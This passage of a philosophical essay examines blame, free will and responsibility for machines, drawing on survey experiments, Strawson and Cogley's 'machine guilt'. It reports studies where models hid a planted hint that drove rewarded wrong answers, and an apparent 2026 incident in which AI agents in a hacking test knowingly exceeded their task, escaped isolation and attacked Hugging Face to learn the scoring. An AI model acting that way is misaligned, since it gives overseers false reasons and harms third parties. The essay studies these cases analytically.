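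Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger test in 2025. They gave two models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. They also trained models on questions where following a planted hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of six set-ups they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

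Newer models may do better or worse, and the rate depends partly on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports 2025 findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but it may have to write down the steps of a hard calculation to finish it. The paper also describes 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

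Measured faithfulness also depends on how researchers decide whether a passing reference to a professor counts as admitting that the hint made a difference. They usually leave this decision to a classifier, a program that sorts the answers. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how much the result varies with the classifier. A single percentage for how honest models are about their reasons would therefore mean very little.

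### Where the comparison with people holds

The 26 per cent of swaps that people noticed and the 25 per cent of hints that Claude mentioned measure different things. People in the photograph experiments explained a choice that somebody else had switched, while the models explained answers they had actually given but left out something that had influenced them.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a closer human parallel in 1977. They had asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and 40 per cent chose the rightmost pair while 12 per cent chose the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. The shoppers' explanations, like the models', were plausible but left out a cause that the researchers could see only by comparing many choices.

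The comparison breaks down because the explanations come at different times. The shoppers explained their choices after making them, so their explanations could not have affected those choices. A model usually writes its reasoning first and then uses that text to produce its answer, so the text, like notes someone makes while doing a sum, can be part of the cause even if it leaves something out.

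Asking a model about an earlier answer is more like the photograph experiment. If somebody secretly edits the conversation so that the model seems to have recommended a different holiday, the model may have no other record of what it recommended. A person who defends the wrong photograph has at least seen the right one and could have remembered it.

Models are also much easier to test than people. Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times, with and without the professor's remark, and earlier attempts won't affect later ones. Repeating the test on a shopper is harder because comparing the stockings the first time slightly changes the shopper.

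### Evidence that reasons guide conduct

If a reason guides a decision, changing the facts behind the reason should change the decision. *Position* (2026) describes a test of this kind for language models. Researchers read the model's reasoning, find the factor presented there as decisive, and write a new version of the question in which that factor is different. The reasoning counts as faithful if the model's answers to both versions match what its reasoning implies.

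Suppose a manager rejects a woman's job application, saying she has too little experience. Researchers could send the manager applications that are identical except for the years of experience, and others that differ only in the applicant's name. If more experience gets the applicant an interview and a different name changes nothing, the manager's stated reason is probably the real one. If the name determines the outcome instead, the stated reason is wrong, even if the manager sincerely believes it. Researchers could use the same applications to test a language model that screens candidates. They could also edit the model's written reasoning to see whether it affects the decision.

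In the experiment by Maoz and colleagues, people followed their earlier ratings of the charities much more closely when the money depended on their choices. This is what we would expect if their values guided the choices that mattered, though it does not prove that they consciously consulted those values.

There is also evidence that conscious plans change what people do. Sarah Milne, Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran reported in 2002 that 91 per cent of students who had written down when and where they would exercise said they did so the following week, compared with 38 per cent of a control group. The figures are self-reported and may be too high, but the difference is large. It suggests that forming an intention can be what List calls a difference-making cause, even if unconscious brain processes carry it out.

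*Position* also proposes training models on tests like these to teach them to give reasons that match their behaviour. The reasons a model gives can be true even if it gives them only because its developers rewarded it for doing so. Likewise, a child can truthfully say why she hit her brother even if she does so only because her parents brought her up to.

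## How people judge human and machine wrongdoers

Philosophers on both sides of the free-will debate often claim that ordinary people agree with them. Robert Kane, a libertarian about free will, wrote that most people start out as incompatibilists, who think nobody could be responsible if determinism were true. Many compatibilists believe the opposite. Researchers can test these claims by asking people. Most people could be wrong about whether a killer or a robot really deserves blame, so their answers can't settle that question, but they do matter to any argument that relies on what people supposedly find obvious.

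### Responsibility in a determined universe

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) asked University of Utah students to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, so when John decides to have French fries for lunch, he could not have decided anything else. Universe B is the same except that the past does not completely cause human decisions. Over 90 per cent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

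Some of the students then answered a general question about whether anyone in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions. Eighty-six per cent said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Seventy-two per cent said that Bill was fully responsible. The researchers also tried a shorter version in which Bill stabs his family, in case the longer story had made students forget which universe he lived in. Half the students still said he could be fully responsible, compared with the 14 per cent who said yes to the general question.

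Nichols and Knobe suspected that emotion made the difference, so they compared two specific crimes, one much more upsetting than the other. Most students said a man in Universe A who regularly cheats on his taxes could not be fully responsible, but a clear majority said a serial rapist in the same universe could be. In Universe B, most said both men could be.

One explanation is that people really are incompatibilists, but horror at a crime stops them from applying their own theory. Nichols and Knobe thought their evidence favoured this explanation, but did not consider the matter settled. Another is that people normally rely on feelings to judge responsibility, so the general question elicits a theory they rarely use. Similarly, asking people to state the rules of syntax would not teach us much about how they speak. People whose illness has damaged their emotional responses also make some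 very strange moral judgments, which suggests that removing emotion does not simply improve judgment.

Either way, the result helps to explain how someone can agree that we are all meat-bots and still want the man who burgled her flat to go to prison. The parity argument is usually put in general terms, and people are most willing to give up the idea of responsibility when it is discussed that way. But even if anger distorts people's judgments about particular crimes, the students' general theory could also be mistaken.

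An earlier experiment by Eddy Nahmias and his colleagues had seemed to show that people were compatibilists. Participants read about a supercomputer that predicts, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank, which he does. Eighty-three per cent of them blamed him. In a much larger survey, *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (2019), 5,268 people in twenty countries tended to hold a wrongdoer responsible even if he had no alternative or was not the ultimate source of what he did. This counts against Galen Strawson's claim that ordinary thinking already contains the demand that people be responsible for how they are. It does not affect the rest of his argument, since the demand could be correct even if few people make it.

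### Whether people understood the question

These percentages mean little if people misunderstood the stories. Dylan Murray and Nahmias found that many participants took determinism to imply that John would have chosen French fries whatever he wanted or believed. Philosophers call this bypassing. Determinism does not imply it, because John's liking for fries can be one of the causes of his decision. Someone who thinks John's wishes make no difference in Universe A has a good reason to excuse him, but it isn't the reason incompatibilists give.

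Other people make the opposite mistake, called intrusion, and bring free choice back into a universe that has none. When researchers asked about the supercomputer, more than half of participants said there was some chance the man would not do what it had predicted. Intrusion could make people look like compatibilists when they have not accepted that the man's action was determined.

*Failure to Comprehend Determinism or Failure to Measure Comprehension?* (Cova and Martinez, 2024) reviews attempts to measure how common these errors are. In one study by Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues, 57 per cent of participants made the intrusion error and 91 per cent the bypassing error. Ninety per cent made a third error, fatalism, the belief that things would have turned out the same even if earlier events had been different. A later study used seven stories from the research literature, and fewer than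 3 per cent of participants made no mistakes.

Cova and Martinez think the test questions were partly at fault. Someone who believes that John would have had fries no matter what cannot consistently believe that he might not have had them. Yet if 90 per cent accepted the first claim and 57 per cent the second, at least 47 per cent accepted both. They are more likely to have read one of the questions differently from the researchers. The studies also recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, where the quality of answers had recently fallen. In their own experiments, Cova and Martinez found far fewer intrusion errors.

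Joshua Knobe responds differently, arguing that people mean what they say. In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (Knobe, 2025), he points out that people say a human being's actions in a determined universe would not depend on her beliefs and values. When asked about a computer in the same universe, they say its output would still depend on its data and code. They also think that a person there could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist one. Knobe concludes that people see human action as so unlike the workings of a computer that determinism would disrupt only human action.

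If he is right, many people would reject the parity argument's premise about humans before hearing the rest, though this would not be evidence that the premise is false. Their rejection would also explain why it seems natural to object that a machine "only does what it was programmed to do" but strange to say the same of a person.

Sam Murray, replying to Knobe, argued that people have no settled idea of determinism. In his studies, a fair number of participants agreed both that a man would do something no matter what and that there was a slight chance he would not. Knobe answered that people feel pulled both ways, as philosophers do, but unlike philosophers don't spend decades trying to resolve the conflict. In *Conflicting Intuitions*, Knobe (2026) extends this to other philosophical problems, arguing that the conflict is largely within individuals rather than between groups. A survey probably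 can't decide between Knobe and Murray, because both would expect contradictory answers. On either view, common sense supports neither compatibilists nor their opponents.

### People whom someone designed

Alfred Mele's zygote argument depends on the judgment that a man is not responsible for doing what a goddess designed him to do. Cova tested whether people make this judgment in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*. In his version, the goddess knows for certain that at thirty the man will kill his aunt for her money. Participants rated the man's responsibility, his blameworthiness and whether he deserved punishment on a scale from −3 to 3, and Cova combined the answers.

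Eighty-six per cent of these scores were above zero, so most people held Bill responsible even though the goddess had designed him to kill. The average score was 1.90, lower than the 2.73 he received when she had nothing to do with his birth. Determinism probably did not cause this drop, because the score was not significantly higher when she could foresee the murder with only 95 per cent confidence.

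When the designed Bill instead used his inheritance to found a homeless shelter, people gave him as much credit as they gave an ordinary Bill. In a second experiment, Bill found a wallet containing $500 and either kept or returned it. Most people again held him responsible, and the goddess's role affected their judgments only slightly, if at all.

Cova explains the difference between the murder and the shelter using what psychologists call the deep self, a person's real, deeply held values. People tend to think that others are good deep down, so they more readily believe that a designed philanthropist is being himself than that a designed murderer is. This explanation fits most but not all of the results. People gave the designed philanthropist just as much credit as the ordinary one, even though they thought the designed one acted less from his deep self.

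Chandra Sripada had found something similar using a story about a man whom a scientist raises from infancy to kill a particular woman. People held the man less responsible than one with no such history, but they held him more responsible when Sripada added a paragraph saying that he understood right and wrong, had his own hopes and values, and was "not a robot who simply does as others instruct".

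Mele doubts that untrained people's opinions on such complicated cases count for much, and would rather ask people who have thought hard about free will but remain undecided. Cova replies that responsibility is an everyday idea, not a technical one for experts. He has a point, but people can still apply an everyday idea inconsistently, as the students in Utah seem to have done.

The results are more useful as a test of Hakli and Mäkelä's proposal that people doubt robots can be responsible because robots' values are compelled. If design caused this doubt, we would expect people to excuse Bill too, and they mostly don't. Perhaps they excuse robots because robots seem unable to feel or understand, or because a robot's values seem more rigid than Bill's. An experiment that gave Bill's exact history and abilities to a machine could help separate these explanations.

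### A runaway train in a coal mine

In the mid-2010s, before most people had used a conversational AI system, Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and their colleagues began studying how people blame robots. They used a story about four coal miners trapped in a train with no brakes, which will crash into a wall and kill them. A repairman can switch the train to a side track, where it will kill one miner who is wearing a headset and can't hear it. In some versions, "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" makes the decision instead.

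People blamed the repairman more for switching the train than for doing nothing, but they blamed the robot more for doing nothing. Around 30 per cent dismissed the idea that a machine could be a moral agent. The others justified their verdicts on the robot and the man in much the same way, mentioning the number of lives, whether it was permissible to act, and whether the agent had a choice.

The experiments do not explain the reversal. People may sympathise with a man who cannot bring himself to kill someone, but see no reason why a robot should hesitate. Or they may expect a machine to count lives because machines are good at counting. The reversal also seems to depend on the wording. The researchers could make the difference between man and robot disappear by writing that the agent could "direct the train toward the single miner", which draws attention to the victim.

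Malle and his colleagues then wondered what kind of robot people had been imagining. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reports three studies that added drawings to the story. Some people saw a mechanical-looking robot and others a humanoid one, but the text described both in the same words. The reversal appeared only with the mechanical robot. People's judgments of the humanoid robot were closer to their judgments of the man.

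This is good evidence that a company could change how much people blame its robot by giving it a face. It is poor evidence about how much blame a robot deserves, since the two robots in the story made the same decision, as far as anyone could tell. People may have taken the human shape as a sign of a more human mind, but that shape is easy to build, and engineers can put the same software into either body.

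The studies also asked how much blame the robot "deserves", on a slider from none at all to the most possible. A participant who moves the slider halfway may mean only that the robot malfunctioned badly, or that somebody should change how it works. The answers therefore do not show that people think robots can deserve to suffer, which is the kind of responsibility that free-will sceptics deny.

### Whether people want machines to decide

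Blaming a machine for a decision is different from wanting it to make the decision. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reported nine studies on whether people want machines to decide. In the first, people read that either a human driver or a computer program would make life-and-death decisions in a new car model, and they rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

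Other studies found the same aversion to machines that made parole, medical and military decisions. People still preferred a human when they were told that the decision had turned out well, so fear of bad results does not fully explain the aversion. The aversion was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor fully feel. Many participants would probably have some sympathy with Himma and Véliz, who think that a moral agent must be conscious.

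Bigman and Gray tried three ways of making machines more acceptable. Letting the machine advise while a human made the final decision helped. So did stressing that the machine was more expert than the human, provided that the advantage was very obvious. Making the machine seem more able to feel did not help, which is surprising if people object partly to its lack of feeling. Participants may not have believed that the machine had feelings, or they may have disliked machine decisions for some other reason and mentioned feelings because that sounded like a good reason.

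Someone can also oppose machine judges while believing that a machine could be a moral agent. Most of us accept that a stranger is a moral agent, but would not want a stranger to decide parole cases.

Malle and Scheutz expected attitudes to change as people got to know real robots, so these results describe attitudes then better than attitudes now. A more recent experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026), put people in charge of overseeing an intelligent system. It gave them one, two, four or six actions to choose from and asked how responsible they, the system and its developer were. The number of actions strongly affected how much responsibility people assigned to themselves. It had a weaker effect on how much they assigned to the system and no significant effect on how much they assigned to the developer. Having more than two options made no significant difference, so people seem to have cared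 whether they had a choice at all, not how many options they had.

### Whether doubting free will makes people behave worse

Some people who suspect that the meat-bot picture is true still think it would be dangerous to spread it. The best-known evidence comes from two experiments that Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published in 2008. In the first, thirty students read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick, which for half of them said that scientists now regard free will as an illusion. They then did twenty sums on a computer and were told that, because of a fault, each answer would appear unless they pressed the space bar. Students who had read that free will was an illusion let the answer appear about fourteen times on average, and the others about ten. In the second experiment, people marked their own tests and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Those who had read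 statements denying free will took more money.

Other researchers had trouble repeating this. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, challenged people's belief in free will and found no effect on their moral behaviour or on how much they blamed and punished others. They then tried six ways of challenging the belief and still found no effect on blame. In 2020, Nadelhoffer and his colleagues could not reproduce the cheating result either.

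The most thorough test is a meta-analysis. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow et al., 2022) pooled the results of 145 experiments. Ninety-five of them were unpublished, which matters because experiments that find no effect often go unpublished. Texts and exercises meant to weaken belief in free will lowered it by roughly 0.3 of a standard deviation and raised belief in determinism by roughly 0.2. The researchers found no evidence that these shifts in belief changed what people did.

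Even the small change in belief may not last. In *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will* (2026), people read a text arguing against free will in one session and reported their beliefs in another. Because people sometimes give the answers they think an experimenter wants, the researchers kept participants in the third experiment from connecting the two sessions. In that experiment, the text had no lasting effect on beliefs.

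These are good reasons to stop citing the cheating result, but not to conclude that belief in free will has no influence on anyone. Reading a page of Crick is very different from growing up convinced that nobody controls their life. The experiments also don't test how people behave once they believe that ethics is an illusion.

New positive results still appear. Andrade, Gamboa and Campo-Redondo (2026), in *Free will and trolley dilemmas*, gave Venezuelan students either a determinist text adapted from Crick or a neutral one about neuroscience. Those who read the determinist text were less willing to pull a switch in a dilemma like the one in the coal mine. But the experiment had only 88 participants, and the result narrowly met the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.0385). It is also unclear whether leaving the switch alone is worse behaviour, since Malle's participants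 thought it was the less blameworthy choice for a human.

If the cheating effect had been real, it would have been a reason to be careful about how we teach people about free will, but not a reason to believe in it, just as the comfort many people get from believing in heaven does not show that heaven exists.

### Blame without free will

Free-will sceptics say that people could go on holding each other to account without deserved blame. Rationale (2026) describes experiments that bear on whether they would. People with weakened belief in free will still said that a wrongdoer was responsible and at fault, and ought to try not to cause harm, but they blamed the wrongdoer less intensely. This is fairly close to what Pereboom and Caruso recommend. It is harder to reconcile with Monroe's experiments, which found no effect on blame, unless people can feel less angry with someone while giving the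 same verdict. According to Rationale, its survey of 8,917 people in 44 countries supports its findings.

In *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment*, a 2026 study in Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom, people read about a healthcare worker who had committed a serious crime against an older adult. Those who believed more strongly in free will chose harsher sentences, although their belief explained only a modest part of the variation in sentencing. The survey cannot show which came first, and people who want severe punishment may believe in free will partly because it justifies that punishment.

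People's moral judgments seem to depend much more on what they believe about the particular wrongdoer than on whether they believe in free will. When Monroe and colleagues changed how much choice a person in a story appeared to have, readers' moral judgments changed a great deal, although changing their general belief in free will had made no difference. A shoplifter's lawyer would probably do better to show that someone had threatened the client than to persuade the jury that nobody has free will. If people judge machines the same way, they will care more about whether a particular machine could have acted differently than about whether machines in general can be free.

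## Who should answer for what machines do

When a lawyer tells a jury that somebody threatened her client, she is offering an ordinary excuse. P. F. Strawson, on whose work Wilby draws, thought such excuses reveal what responsibility is. His lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) starts from the resentment and gratitude people feel about how others treat them. If a man treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you resent only the contempt. For Strawson, holding the man responsible means treating him as open to that resentment. You expect some regard from him, and if he fails to show it, you demand it and think he owes you an apology.

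Some excuses, such as "he didn't see your hand", show that the man meant no harm, though you could still resent him for other things he does. Others, such as "he is only two", show that it makes little sense to demand regard from a child yet. You then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which you manage, train or treat someone rather than quarrel with him. None of these excuses rests merely on the action having causes, so Strawson concluded that determinism, if true, would not excuse everybody. He also doubted that people could give up resentment and gratitude altogether, whatever they believed about determinism.

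Free-will sceptics can reply that a practice may be unfair even if it is hard to give up. That seems right, although Pereboom's forward-looking version, in which people ask wrongdoers to explain themselves and reform, keeps much of what Strawson described. Strawson's account is useful for judging machines because we don't have to settle whether a machine is free before asking whether it makes sense to demand anything of it.

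### Whether a machine can take part

Suppose a village hall uses an AI agent for bookings, and the agent gives a couple's wedding date to a dog show. When the bride complains, the agent works out what went wrong, admits that it should have checked with her, apologises and finds another hall. A two-year-old could do none of this. The philosopher Gary Watson, developing Strawson's account, treated blame as a form of communication, so blaming someone makes sense only if they can understand it. Judging only by its behaviour, the agent seems to meet that condition.

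It is less clear that the agent showed the bride any ill will. If it misread a date, she has no more reason to resent it than to resent a volunteer who made the same mistake. If a volunteer had given her date away because they ranked the dog show's larger fee above their promise to her, she would certainly resent them. Whether she should resent the agent for doing the same depends on whether that ranking amounts to not caring about her, which it may not if only a being that can care about people can fail to care about them.

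When a machine causes harm, most people would hold whoever made or runs it responsible. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this is sometimes unjustified. He thought people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it, and the makers and users of a machine that keeps learning may not be able to do either. If the machine isn't responsible either, nobody is, and Matthias called this the responsibility gap.

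Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, in *Find the Gap* (2024), call this focus on knowledge and control a red herring. Research on the mind suggests that people often do not know why they acted and control their behaviour less than they suppose. If such failings ruled out responsibility, they would rule it out for most of us. This is another parity argument, but they do not conclude that nobody is responsible. They draw on philosophers who think we hold people responsible partly to make them better at noticing moral reasons and acting on them. A boy who often hears "how would you like it?" may start to ask himself the question, even if he had little self-knowledge or control at first. Something similar might work with a machine.

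Vallor and Vierkant think the missing element is mutual vulnerability. They now supervise a doctoral project on the subject, and the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap* describes a critical imbalance between AI systems and the people they affect. In the village, the bride's anger would hurt a volunteer, and his neighbours might stop trusting him. She is vulnerable too, because complaining shows how much she had relied on him, and he could hurt her again by shrugging. The booking agent can spoil her wedding, but she probably can't harm it in return, and it could send the same graceful apology to a thousand brides without losing anything.

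This explains better than the agent's lack of control why its apology seems hollow. But vulnerability is a flawed test of who is blameworthy, because a dictator may be safe from everyone he harms, and we don't think this makes him less to blame. It only makes blaming him less effective. Vallor and Vierkant can accept this, since the theories they draw on justify blame largely by its effects. Their argument also suggests that if the agent has nothing to lose, the bride can direct her demands at the people who profit from it, because they do have something to lose.

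### Machine guilt

John Danaher (2016) worried about a related problem, which he called the retribution gap. When something terrible happens, people want somebody to suffer for it, but a robot doesn't seem to deserve punishment and its makers may not deserve it either. In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley reports Danaher's fear that people would look for scapegoats, such as programmers who had taken every reasonable care.

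Cogley thinks future robots could deserve blame themselves. He uses Robert Sparrow's case of an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and adds the detail that the aircraft knew of a recent surrender that had turned out to be a trick. Sparrow argued that we could not justly punish anyone for the bombing, because the programmers may have warned of the risk, the commander did not choose the target, and the aircraft cannot suffer in a way that would matter morally to us. If it could, sending it to war would put another vulnerable being at risk, which the army wanted to avoid.

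Cogley's reply runs as follows.

1. People are too unpredictable for a robot to work well among them by following fixed rules, so it has to learn.
2. Humans learn how to behave in new situations partly from other people's blame.
3. A robot that works among people therefore needs an internal state that responds to blame by correcting its errors.
4. Blame serves to mark an action as wrong and to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot with such a state could act wrongly, admit it and say what it was changing.
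5. So the robot could deserve blame.

Cogley calls this state "machine guilt". It has to represent that the robot did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and change how the robot assesses similar actions in future. After criticism, the aircraft might give more weight to a white flag and less to a single trick. Human guilt does this too, but it also hurts, and Cogley thinks engineers could leave out the pain.

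The step from correcting errors to deserving blame is the hardest to accept. An email filter changes its behaviour when a user marks a message as wrongly sorted, yet nobody thinks it deserves blame. Cogley can answer that the filter has no concept of wrongdoing, but he then has to explain how representing an attack as wrong differs from representing it as something that lowers a score. Semler's account of understanding might help, since a robot that could explain why it is wrong to kill people who have surrendered, and apply that reason to a new case, would be relying on more than a score. Even so, it would deserve blame only in the sense that blaming it could serve blame's purpose, and free-will sceptics do not deny that kind of desert.

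Cogley goes further and argues for punishing robots. He argues that if deterrence, moral education, restoring trust or expressing condemnation justifies punishing a soldier, it can also justify disabling or destroying the aircraft in a way that condemns what it did. He admits this may not strictly be punishment, because punishment by definition harms its target. But if we hurt human offenders because the pain of guilt helps them reform, punishing a robot that can reform without pain is easier to justify. If we would miss seeing the wrongdoer suffer, he thinks we should question our reasons for punishing people.

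But these purposes rarely require punishment when the offender is a machine. Destroying an aircraft teaches it nothing, and engineers can correct every other aircraft of its type without making an example of one. Cogley concedes near the end that robots could revise their values as soon as people told them they had done wrong. Public condemnation remains the strongest of these reasons to punish a machine. The dead soldiers' families might want the army to declare that the attack was a crime and not a glitch, but they might also feel insulted if the army scrapped an aircraft and considered the matter closed.

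Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller suggest judging military robots as we judge bridges. If engineers were right to build a bridge to withstand the worst rain in five hundred years, and the worst rain in a thousand years destroys it, nobody is to blame. Some killings by robots would likewise be nobody's fault, provided that the robots put civilians at less risk than human armies would, and kept that risk as low as the technology allows. Cogley answers that the same reasoning would excuse a war criminal from an unusually well-trained battalion. We accept that some bridges will fail, but we do not treat a soldier's crime as part of an acceptable failure rate, because the soldier chose it. Cogley's answer works only if the robot also chose, in whatever sense the soldier did, so someone who thinks that machines never choose can still accept the comparison with bridges.

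### Deciding what to let machines do

Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe think philosophers should stop arguing about whether machines are moral agents. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), they describe a stalemate between a standard view, on which moral agency requires things like consciousness and free will, and a functionalist view, on which it depends on what a system does. Floridi and Sanders, who take the functionalist view, count a machine as accountable without holding it responsible. Behdadi and Munthe find the debate confused and of little practical use. They propose asking instead how, and how far, people should include machines in practices that normally assume every participant is a moral agent.

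This lets the village hall committee split one large question into several smaller ones, which it could settle without agreeing on whether the agent is a moral agent. The committee could let the agent make promises about dates, because it can check whether the agent keeps them. It might let the agent explain a mistake but require a person to apologise, since the bride wants to hear from someone who cares about what went wrong. It would have no reason to fine the agent, which owns nothing.

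The older questions still matter, because whether to punish a machine depends partly on whether it can suffer. But the new approach shows which of them matter for which decision. A promise requires reliability, which the committee can test, but nobody can yet test whether the agent feels remorse. The approach also prevents the mistake of assuming that a machine included in one practice must be included in all of them.

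### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had by mistake received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

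Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning. They found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned task. We would usually hold it against a person if they wrote this and carried on. At least one agent refused to take part and called what another was doing malicious. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*, a reader asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it. The request shows how easily people extend Strawson's practice to machines, in gratitude as well as blame.

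Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explained that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, but not whether the company's safeguards were effective. The investigators held nobody answerable, and a report with these limits inevitably describes the agents as the main actors. It is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI had been careless.

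OpenAI treated the attack as a technical problem that the whole industry faces. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that in August the company acknowledged that its models had got around controls meant to isolate them, and that it promised stricter isolation and more monitoring. After California sued in November, a spokesperson quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) referred to "misaligned model activity" and said the state seemed to be singling OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. So OpenAI accepted that it had to prevent another attack, but in this reply it did not accept fault for the last one.

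California held OpenAI responsible for the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company missed or ignored warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. Attorney General Rob Bonta said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines", as reported by Wells (2026) in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

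If the state's allegations are true, Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise here. OpenAI could not have predicted which agents would attack which company, but it did not need to predict this to be responsible. Similarly, a man who leaves his gate open knowing that his dog bites is to blame when it bites the postman, even if he expected it to bite someone else, or nobody that day. A machine's unpredictability is not enough to create the gap. Such a gap may sometimes occur, but only if the makers could not have foreseen even the general kind of harm, or if they took all reasonable precautions and it happened anyway.

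Criminal law could still leave a gap. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, pointed out that hacking is a crime only if somebody does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack Hugging Face. California avoids this problem by suing under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances. It has asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. California also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, Xinhua reports.

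### Whether this requires a view on free will

California's case does not depend on whether the agents were free. OpenAI would have had a duty to contain them whether they met all of List's conditions for free will or were no freer than thermostats. Similarly, a school that takes teenagers abroad has a duty to send teachers, although the teenagers make their own choices. Even if some agents deserved blame, OpenAI would not necessarily deserve less, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide.

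The case does not depend on whether OpenAI's managers have free will either, at least in the sense that basic desert requires. A free will sceptic can support an order to improve monitoring because it protects people, and fines because they give every AI company a reason to be careful. Taking back profits only removes a gain the company should not have had. None of these measures requires anyone at OpenAI to deserve to suffer. If prosecutors asked for a manager to go to prison simply because he deserved it, they would need a view on free will.

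California has to assume that OpenAI could have taken better precautions, but only in the everyday sense that a woman with enough money could have repaid a loan. The state has to show that the company knew about the danger and had the staff, money and time to do something about it. Sceptics and compatibilists can both use these facts to work out what orders and penalties could change.

A court can make demands of OpenAI because the company can understand an order, has people who can carry it out, and loses money if they don't. Its AI agents could understand an order too, but they own nothing, and engineers can change or delete them with or without their agreement. The court therefore has good reason to direct its order at the company rather than the agents.

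### Blaming the machine

Companies have an interest in saying that their machines acted on their own. This may be true, but a company can still be at fault, just as an owner who leaves the gate open can be at fault for what the dog does. Cogley's proposal could make the excuse more tempting, because publicly destroying a robot is an easy way for a company to look as if it has taken responsibility. An army could be tempted in the same way, since it would probably find it easier to scrap an aircraft than to put a general on trial.

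A company's employees can also excuse their own conduct without mentioning the machine. Suppose three managers will approve a risky test only if the containment is secure, the monitoring works and the models are reasonably well behaved. They vote on each condition separately.

| | Containment secure | Monitoring works | Models well behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | yes | yes | no |
| Second manager | yes | no | yes |
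| Third manager | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Suppose managers vote on a test, and it goes ahead although each of them would have cancelled it if she had decided alone. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses votes with this structure, in which people can cite their own consistent votes as evidence that they are not responsible for the result. This problem can arise without a machine. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap for AI always comes down either to this sort of problem, in which many people each contribute a little, or to the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group.

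That seems too strong if a machine could ever be blameworthy in its own right, but it fits how companies now use AI. In the managers' case, it makes sense to hold the company responsible for having a procedure that could approve a test none of them wanted. Otherwise the company could avoid responsibility by dividing its decisions among enough people and machines.

### Excusing the human

The opposite danger is that people excuse themselves by saying that they are machines too. An engineer who switched off an alarm to meet a deadline might argue that his genes, his upbringing and his bonus made him do it. In an ancient story, Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, was beating a slave for theft. The slave said that he had been fated to steal, and Zeno replied that he had been fated to be beaten as well. The reply shows that fate cannot protect a thief from punishment, since the punishment would be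 fated too, but it does not show that the slave deserved the beating.

On Strawson's approach, we ask the engineer for a more specific excuse. If his manager threatened to fire him, or nobody told him what the alarm was for, we should blame him less. The bonus explains what he did but doesn't excuse it, because it shows that he cared more about money than about the people the alarm protected. California treats OpenAI's motives in much the same way. In its complaint, it calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety, and this explanation is part of the accusation.

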